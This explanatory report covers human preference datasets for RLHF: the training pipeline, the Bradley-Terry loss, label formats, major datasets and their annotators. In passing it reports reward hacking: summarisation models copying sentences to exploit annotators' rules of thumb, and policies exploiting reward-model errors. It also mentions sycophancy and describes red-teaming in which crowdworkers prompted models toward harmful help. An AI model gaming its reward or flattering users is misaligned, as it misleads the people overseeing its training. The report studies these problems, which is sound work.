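# Human preference datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback: what they contain, how they are split, and how far they measure values

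## How choices between responses train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kind of response that people choose over others. A language model writes two or more candidate responses to a prompt, which is a request or a conversation awaiting a reply. A person, called the annotator, picks the better one, and the label records that choice. A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and labels. Developers use it to make the model's later responses more like the chosen ones.

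RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which developers do after a language model has learned to predict text from the internet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into instruction tuning, in which the model imitates written examples; preference fine-tuning, which is mostly RLHF and related methods; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference data matter most where no such check exists, as with tone, format and much of what users mean by a helpful answer.

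Researchers often describe the resulting model as aligned with "human preferences" or "human values", as though the two meant the same thing. How the training procedure uses each choice partly determines whether a preference dataset can support the claim about values.

### Why developers ask for choices

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the learner did. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. Most tasks have no built-in score, and writing a formula for one is harder than it looks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the origin of the modern method, gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't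 what people wanted.

Language tasks have the same problem. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted that BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, is a poor measure of quality, and that systems optimising it directly produce degenerate output. OpenAI gave a similar reason for using human choices to train InstructGPT, the models with which it first brought this research into a product. Its post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the aims as complex, subjective and not fully captured by simple automatic metrics. Lambert illustrates the problem with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Unlike the question of who the president is, the question of which poem is better has no factual answer, so someone has to choose.

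Developers also train models to imitate good responses written by people, but this limits the training signal to what the writers can produce. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. For example, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human judgments. Few people could work out how to move the robot's joints, but almost anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that this doesn't hold when the answer is a bare "yes" or "no", because judging it takes as much work as answering the question. It does hold when the answer includes an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than writing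 one.

A reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict people's choices and used it for most of the judging. Their contractors compared clips one to two seconds long, averaged three to five seconds per pair, and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. The team asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Annotators of language models now also give several other forms of label.

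Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make a model continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style. For summarisation they used 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The annotators rated these summaries highly, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb that the annotators used to judge them.

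### From annotator to policy

Lambert gives the example of a user who writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One candidate response bluntly tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, calling the stress a normal reaction, suggesting one quick run-through and telling the user to rest. Suppose an annotator picks the warm response. The prompt, the two responses and that pick make up one comparison.

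The next steps follow the recipe that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out for InstructGPT, and that Lambert treats as canonical. The team began with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answered questions instead of merely continuing text.

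The contractors then ranked between four and nine candidate responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses yield six and nine yield 36. Ranking produces many comparisons for little work, but comparisons from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled them as if they were separate observations, the model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping every comparison from a prompt in the same training step fixed this.

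Developers use these comparisons to train the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model so that its scores predict the annotators' choices. If annotators preferred the warm response about the presentation to the blunt one, the model should score the warm one higher, and developers hope it will also give higher scores to warm responses to other worried users.

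The last stage trains the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. Ouyang and colleagues drew on about 31,000 further prompts, this time with no human labels at all. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Leaving out an optional term that preserves the model's general language skills, the policy $\pi$ maximises

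$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's response, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty because a policy that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

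Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. The gain from this training was large by the standards of 2022, when annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

In this setup, annotators never read most of the responses the policy generates during training. Their choices affect the policy only through the reward model, which has to generalize from them to prompts and responses that no annotator judged.

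*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train the policy on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the policy gives to the chosen and rejected responses, each measured relative to the starting model. This works because, for any set of scores, the policy that best meets the objective above has a known formula. Rearranging that formula gives the score in terms of the policy's probabilities, so the policy serves as an implicit reward model.

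### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

Both routes need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way of rating tournament players. It assumes that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

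$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means the annotator chooses the first response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compared this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

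To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicted the label badly. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with the natural logarithm, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset.

Suppose the reward model gives the warm response about the presentation a score of 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator chooses the warm response. If the annotator chose it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator chose the blunt one, the loss is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. A reward model that gave both responses the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way, which is 0.38 more than the loss for the correct prediction and 0.62 less than the loss for the wrong one.

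The loss also makes each label change the scores in proportion to the probability the reward model had assigned to the rejected response. At a gap of 1, a vote for the warm response widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for the blunt one narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These changes balance when 73 annotators in 100 choose the warm response, so the gap stays at 1. The result is the same whether the split comes from one annotator who chooses inconsistently or from a hundred annotators with different settled opinions.

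The formula implies that the chance of a person picking the lower-scoring response approaches zero as the gap in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

Because only the difference between scores enters the formula, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 fit the data exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point. After training the reward model, they shifted all its scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Rafailov and colleagues proved that even adding a different constant for every prompt leaves the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged. So if a response to one prompt scores 1.2 and a response to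 another scores 0.5, the comparisons behind those scores give no reason to call the first response better.

A label therefore means only that the annotator judged one response better than the other. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, which is about 78°C, and the candidate responses give 85°C and 140°C. An annotator may sensibly choose 85°C, and the dataset will then record a wrong answer as chosen. Lambert notes that such cases are ordinary, that the responses may all be correct or all incorrect, and that a model can still learn from the comparison. The model learns a direction of improvement from the label, but not how good either response is.

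### From choices to values

The word "value" has two meanings in this field, and papers on RLHF do not always distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. In discussions of alignment, and in the rest of this report, a value is something a person considers important or good, as distinct from what they choose on one occasion.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Broader claims about human values are nevertheless common, and they require more of the data than training does. A reward model can predict choices, and a policy can earn higher scores, even if the choices reveal nothing about what anyone considers important. To conclude from the annotator's pick of the warm response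 that, for example, "people value compassion", one has to accept five steps.

1. The responses offered differ in the respects that matter. One reply to the panicking user is warm and the other is blunt, so a choice between them can carry information about warmth. A choice between two equally warm replies could not.
2. The annotator has a stable preference between them, and the label records it. Shown the same pair next week, the annotator would pick the warm reply again.
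3. The quality that the developers asked the annotator to judge is what drives the choice. If the instructions asked for the more helpful reply, the annotator picked the warm one because it was more helpful, and for no unrelated reason such as its length.
4. What a person prefers in a response shows what that person values. Someone who prefers a compassionate reply from a chatbot holds compassion to be important.
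5. Combining the labels represents the people the model will affect. The pooled choices of the annotators stand in for the users, and for anyone else whom the model's behaviour touches.

The order matters because each step assumes the earlier ones have succeeded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this for steps 2 and 5 in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, saying that researchers have to establish that the labels record preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Leike and colleagues divided the problem differently in 2018. They assumed that a system could learn one user's intentions accurately enough, given sufficient feedback, and left whose preferences should count outside the scope of their paper.

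## What annotators are asked to record

Most preference training uses pairs of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected". Annotators often record something else, such as a score, a ranking, a thumbs up or a vote on a forum post, and developers convert it into pairs. The format of a label limits how much detail it can record about a person's preference, and the conversion usually loses some of that detail.

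### One pair of answers in several forms

A forced choice records which reply the annotator picked, but not how much better they thought it was. If an annotator thinks the blunt reply to the user who panicked about a presentation is good and the warm one slightly better, they pick the warm one, and the label is the same as if the blunt one had been abusive. An annotator who sees no difference also has to pick one, so a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference.

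A tie option avoids this. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, has one. But the usual Bradley-Terry loss requires a winner. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the ties before training. Their reward model therefore never learned from ties, even though a tie suggests that the two scores should be close.

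On a graded scale, annotators record how much better one response is than the other. The number they enter compares the two responses and does not rate the quality of either. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so annotators cannot record a tie. Anthropic's researchers still reduced the eight points to a binary label when they trained the reward model.

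With separate ratings, the annotator scores each response by itself. This shows whether both responses were good or both were bad, which a comparison cannot show. Converting the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" makes a pair rated 4 and 5 identical to a pair rated 1 and 2. But coarse rating scales produce many ties. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark built on users' likes and dislikes, includes a small check on 30 items in which 60% of the pairs tied when responses were scored separately from 1 to 4.

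A ranking puts several responses in order but doesn't record how much better one is than the next. The InstructGPT contractors rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt, and only these rankings were used to train the reward model.

An annotator who gives a thumbs up or down judges a single response without seeing an alternative. The table shows what happens to the two replies in each form of feedback.

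| Form of label | What the annotator records | What remains as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, 1 to 5 | Warm 5, blunt 4 | Warm chosen |
| Five-point comparison | Warm slightly better | Warm chosen |
| Forced choice | Warm | Warm chosen |
| Choice with ties | Warm, or a tie | Warm chosen, or nothing |
| Thumbs up or down | Probably up for both | Nothing |

A developer can infer an annotator's forced choice from their ratings, but not the ratings from the choice. Even inferring the choice assumes that the annotator would order the replies the same way in both formats, and people sometimes reverse themselves.

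Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses can train a model without paired comparisons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that learns from responses marked good or bad and predicts the probability that a new one is good. Some methods train the policy directly on such labels.

### How ratings became pairs in UltraFeedback

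*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used open dataset annotated by GPT-4 rather than people. It contains four responses to each prompt, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. The team gave GPT-4 all four responses at once, hoping to keep the ratings consistent.

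To train a reward model, the team averaged the four scores and marked the response with the higher average as chosen. Averaging hides differences between the individual scores. A response with 5 for helpfulness and 3 for truthfulness has the same average as one with 4 for both, if their other scores match.

Cui and colleagues did keep the size of the difference, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

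$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin is the gap between the two average scores, rescaled to be at most 1. For example, a gap of one point might become a margin of 0.25 and a gap of four points a margin of 1. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 with no margin, 0.39 with the small margin and 0.69 with the large one. Training therefore pushes the reward model's scores further apart when the gap between GPT-4's scores is large.

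Many developers use a version called UltraFeedback Binarized, which has a simpler rule. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the response with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. If the scores are 5, 4, 3 and 1, the pair may be 5 against 4 or 5 against 1, and the binary label is the same in both cases. The rule keeps one of the six pairs that four responses could form.

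Which responses count as "chosen" and "rejected" depends on the pairing rule as well as the annotator's judgments, and the rule also affects the trained model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules on the UltraFeedback prompts. UltraFeedback's own rule raised a model's average on four benchmarks by 0.036, from 0.506. MaxMin, which pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, raised it by 0.111. All of the extra gain came from a truthfulness test and a chat benchmark, while the score for following precise instructions fell slightly. No rule was best for every purpose. Another rule raised the policy's average by 0.137 but improved the reward model much less than MaxMin did.

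*Helpful or Safe?* argues that the binary labels also settle a conflict between values. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the chosen-rejected order in 73.0% and 74.6% of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed in only 45.2%, slightly but significantly below chance. The paper attributes this to collapsing four ratings into one label. That explanation seems incomplete, because GPT-4 was never asked to rate safety separately, so keeping all four ratings would still have left out a safety score.

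### How Reddit votes became pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) contains pairs of comments that people wrote in reply to the same question on Reddit, a site where readers vote posts up or down. SHP infers the preference from the votes, so nobody had to compare the two comments.

The obvious method, which is to prefer the comment with more points, fails because early comments have more time to collect votes. The 2023 documentation from Stanford describes a way round this. Suppose one comment appears at nine in the morning and another at noon. If the noon comment ends up with 60 points and the earlier one with 40, the later comment won despite its shorter exposure, and SHP counts it as preferred. If the later comment has only 30 points, the makers draw no conclusion. (One line in the documentation states the order the other way round, but its introduction and its description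 of the data fields both give this rule.)

SHP also records the ratio of the two scores, here 1.5, as a rough measure of the strength of the preference. SHP suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs above some ratio, such as 2, because these give a stronger signal.

The rule corrects for time, but other factors also affect votes. Scores are public, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts further upvotes, so the result may differ from how people would have voted independently. People may also vote on one comment without reading the other. The makers intended the label to mean "more helpful", but readers also upvote for other reasons. When Sidahmed and colleagues asked a language model to predict the votes, they told it that people also upvote answers for being interesting or entertaining.

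Developers can also make pairs without anyone judging quality. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes one poem with that constraint and one without it, and the poem that follows the constraint becomes the chosen response. Such a pair teaches a model to follow instructions, but it contains no evidence of anyone's preference.

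### Clicks and comments from users

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions but have no particular reason to choose carefully. A company can check paid annotators with questions whose answers it already knows, but it cannot easily do this with users because they write their own prompts.

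Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If a share $p$ of people would prefer the stronger model's response, they assume that a given user picks it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. With $p$ at 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's response 80% of the time, and a user with $\eta$ of 0.5 does so 65% of the time. The developer can then discard the labels of users who seem inattentive.

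This treats departures from the majority as carelessness. In the version that Cai and Li analyse and test, every user has the same underlying rate of preferring the stronger model, so someone who reads closely and prefers the weaker model's style would look like someone clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users to handle such differences, but the choices alone don't show whether a user is careless or has different tastes. An attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same record as one who always prefers it but mostly clicks at random.

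A thumbs down doesn't show whether the answer was wrong or merely too long for this user, but a written comment can. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses a language model to sort comments into those that point out a fault, such as a factual error, and those that express a personal preference, such as "Make it shorter". Fixing the fault would improve the answer for anyone who asked the question, while shortening it might make it worse for others. This distinction is lost if both kinds of comment lead to the same "rejected" label in a preference pair. Edits are more specific than comments because they show which words a person would change. But if a developer only marks the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected, the pair doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

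### Recording how strong a preference is

Knowing how strongly someone prefers one option to another can make it possible to infer their preference between options they never compared. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B. If their preferences fit a single scale, they also prefer B to C, which could not be inferred from two binary labels.

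Their method ranks comparisons by strength of preference, often within one annotator's work, and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the stronger ones. They tried three indicators of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison: response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the difference is clear; the annotators' own labels of a preference as "slight" or "clear"; and agreement among the four annotations.

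Agreement between annotators worked best, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Stated strength raised accuracy by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's annotators also had to give reasons and other details, which took time unrelated to the choice. On MultiPref's own test data, even random strength rankings beat the main baseline, so the RewardBench 2 result is better evidence that the strength information helped.

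Agreement less clearly measures how strongly each person feels. Four people who all find the warm reply slightly better agree completely. If two of them loved it and two hated it, they would agree as little as four people who didn't care. Agreement measures how widely people share a preference, which suits the Bradley-Terry model because its score gaps also represent the share of choices each reply receives. The annotators' own ratings of "slight" and "clear" come closer to what each person felt, but they added little.

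### Conversations, and who should judge them

Lambert explains that in conversations with several turns, developers usually collect a preference only on the last response. If they collect one at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the chosen response. For example, if an annotator picks the warm reply about the presentation, the next message answers that reply, and the dataset doesn't record how the conversation would have gone after the blunt one. By the third turn, the annotator is comparing responses in a conversation shaped by their two earlier choices.

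Developers can make each turn of a conversation a separate training example, with all the earlier messages as its prompt. Lambert warns that this needs care to avoid biasing the data. A ten-turn conversation, for example, would produce ten examples from one person on one subject.

Inspired by John Schulman, lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses. The prompt's writer may reward sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the writer's own views. A stranger has less reason to do so, but has to guess what the writer wanted. About four fifths of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data came from customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors might misread what those customers meant. They told the contractors to infer the intention as well as they could and to skip prompts that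 were too unclear. Separate judges are also impractical for live conversations, because someone has to choose a response before the writer can reply to it.

### What the instructions ask for

The InstructGPT instructions defined three qualities for annotators to consider when picking the better response. A helpful response follows the user's intention, even if the user phrased the question badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful response contains accurate information and corrects false premises. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't. A harmless response doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, institutions or the environment.

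Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether each response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it meant speculating about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content.

The wording and design of a feedback form can also influence what people record, though Lambert notes that researchers have not studied these effects well. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reviewed feedback forms with eBay staff and users and found that a phrase such as "provide helpful feedback" may imply that only some kinds of feedback are welcome. Lambert also observes that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

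When the three InstructGPT qualities conflicted, contractors were asked to put helpfulness to the user first in labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases in the final evaluation. The evaluation instructions let them prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Ouyang and colleagues said that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

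Suppose a user asks how to get a prescription drug without a prescription, and one candidate response explains how while the other refuses. A contractor would probably choose the explanation under the training priorities and the refusal under the evaluation priorities, even if their own opinion of the request had not changed.

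## The main datasets and who made them

Shen, Sharma and Qin note in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers would ideally collect new preferences for each use of a model, but often train reward models on a few public datasets instead. The people who labeled those datasets can therefore influence many models.

Companies made most of these datasets. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released the comparisons that OpenAI used to train models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which HH stands for "helpful and harmless". The chip maker NVIDIA produced the HelpSteer series, which includes the multilingual dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Stanford's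 Reddit dataset and PRISM came from universities. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate chatbots' answers.

The sizes in the table are hard to compare because some are counts of prompts, some of comparisons, and others of votes or ratings of single responses.

| Dataset and year | Size | Prompts and responses | Annotators | Languages and access |
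|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Reddit posts; summaries by models and by the posts' authors | Contractors | English; public |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 training prompts, each with a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Prompts from customers and contractors; OpenAI models | About 40 contractors | Over 96% English; private |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers' own conversations; Anthropic models | Crowdworkers and freelancers | English; public |
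| Stanford Human Preferences, 2023 | 385,563 comparisons, inferred from votes | Reddit questions; Reddit comments | Reddit voters | English; public |
| PRISM, 2024 | 68,371 ratings of single responses | Participants' own conversations; 21 models | 1,500 paid participants | English; public |
| MultiPref, 2024 | 10,461 comparisons with 41,844 labels | 5,323 prompts; six models | 227 crowdworkers and experts | Public |
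| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | 9,125 comparisons | Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | 3 to 5 per comparison | English; public |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Conversations that chatbot users had shared; 17 models | Over 6,400 in all, 3 to 5 per comparison | English and 13 others; public |
| Arena release, July 2025 | About 136,000 votes | Visitors' own prompts; pairs of unnamed models | Visitors | Over 100, just over half English; public |

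InstructGPT's training data contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped ties, because it had 33,207 prompts and each ranking yields between six and 36 comparisons. The prompt count alone makes the dataset look smaller than HH-RLHF. PRISM contains ratings instead of direct comparisons. Participants rated up to four responses to their first message and two to each later one, and these ratings could form at most about 67,000 pairs.

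Stanford's dataset is the largest in the table, but many of its comparisons share a comment. It includes up to 50 comments from each Reddit post, which can form up to 1,225 pairs, though the rules about votes and timing exclude many of them. MultiPref is one of the smallest datasets, but each comparison has four labels, for a total of 41,844 according to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026). Two of the four labels come from crowdworkers and two from screened experts (*Whose Gold?*, 2026). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, an expert here is someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

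Sources give different sizes for Arena's July 2025 release. LMArena (2025), as Arena's operator was then called, announced 140,000 conversations. Hugging Face, which hosts the file, lists 136,000 rows, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* counts 128,287 items. Each row holds one vote, and about 30% of the votes come from visitors who had already voted in the same conversation. The longest conversation contains 118 votes. Arena's earlier releases were smaller. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, contained 33,000 conversations with votes. LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 for a competition to predict which answer users would prefer.

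The reported sizes of HH-RLHF differ more widely. Bai and colleagues list 162,000 comparisons in total, but Stanford's documentation puts the dataset at 91,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes just over 40,000 training examples each for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is about the size of the first of HH-RLHF's three parts. Two papers that report training on HH-RLHF may therefore have used quite different amounts of it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also puts OpenAI's summarization data at 92,000 comparisons instead of 64,832, probably because the larger figure includes comparisons OpenAI collected for evaluation.

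The HelpSteer names are also easy to confuse. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) studies 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each response separately. HelpSteer2-Preference is a different set of labels, made by annotators who compared the two responses directly.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened them in four ways. Candidates marked which texts contained sensitive content and ranked responses, and Ouyang and colleagues compared both sets of judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the team graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6.

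This screening favours people who already judge as the researchers do. It probably made the labels more consistent, but some of the agreement between the contractors and OpenAI comes from how OpenAI chose the contractors. The screening seems to have had little effect on the main result. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without it, and these people preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the first group did.

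Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Nearly nine in ten agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly.

The customer prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with models, where customers were trying earlier versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI told them in a recurring notice that it could train on what they typed. The team removed prompts that began with the same long passage, took no more than about 200 from each organisation and filtered personal information out of the training data. The contractors wrote the other prompts, which the project needed at the start because few customers gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions.

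The contractors classified 45.6% of the customers' prompts as requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. The prompts were usually short, with a median of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A language-detection program classified about 96% of the text as English, but the team thought the true share might be 99% or more because the program made mistakes. The rest was in at least 20 other languages.

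The contractors marked 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for an opinion and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment, so the rankings give little direct evidence of what the contractors thought about right and wrong. Responses to ordinary requests can still differ in ways that people care about, as the warm and blunt replies about the presentation do.

### HH-RLHF

In HH-RLHF, the crowdworkers who chose between responses also wrote the prompts. They chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

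Anthropic set up two separate tasks. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with a question, a document or a plan, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, which developers call red-teaming. For example, they tried to get it to help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language, and they picked the more harmful response. A reward model trained on the harmlessness data therefore has to learn to prefer the response they didn't pick, which is the safer one.

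Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with closer checks. But they also gave the workers longer instructions, with examples, saying that the model should help as a friend or an expert would. In one example, a user asks about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The researchers called a response terrible if it invents a price of $317, and great if it admits that the model can't look up prices and then estimates a few hundred dollars.

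A later message to the regular workers suggested treating factual inaccuracy as a form of harm. Since the helpfulness task already asked for honesty, accuracy could now affect both the helpfulness and harmfulness labels. A crowdworker who followed the suggestion might mark a response as more harmful because it was confidently wrong, while another would do so only if it was dangerous or offensive, and the dataset doesn't distinguish between these labels.

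Roughly 20 US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic judged them by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were rather than by whether their choices agreed with anyone else's, reasoning that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also choose well. It later found that the crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. About 30 people, half of them from Upwork, went on to do the high-priority work, while a larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming.

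The dataset grew in three tranches as the models improved.

| Tranche | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had read sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
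| Online | Models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic left out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference, so the dataset contains few close comparisons. In the online tranche, workers from Upwork could rewrite one of the responses, and Anthropic recorded the rewritten version as better than the original. A person therefore wrote the preferred response in up to a tenth of that tranche.

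Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons come from the first and weakest model, in conversations where crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn. If a worker asked how to rob a bank, and one response refused while the other offered a tip, the worker would pick the tip, so the next two responses they compared would follow a harmful one. Bai and colleagues chose this design because it let workers trick the model as thoroughly as possible, which suited their other research. They came to think that the design was useful for exploring bad behaviour but not for teaching good behaviour, and that it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless harder. They advised other developers to have workers pick the better response instead.

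### Why developers want responses from their own model

A developer who downloads HH-RLHF gets choices between responses that Anthropic's models wrote in 2022 or earlier. Lambert explains that developers prefer "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons of responses from the model they are training or from a close relative. (In reinforcement learning the term is stricter, and refers to data from the latest version of the policy.)

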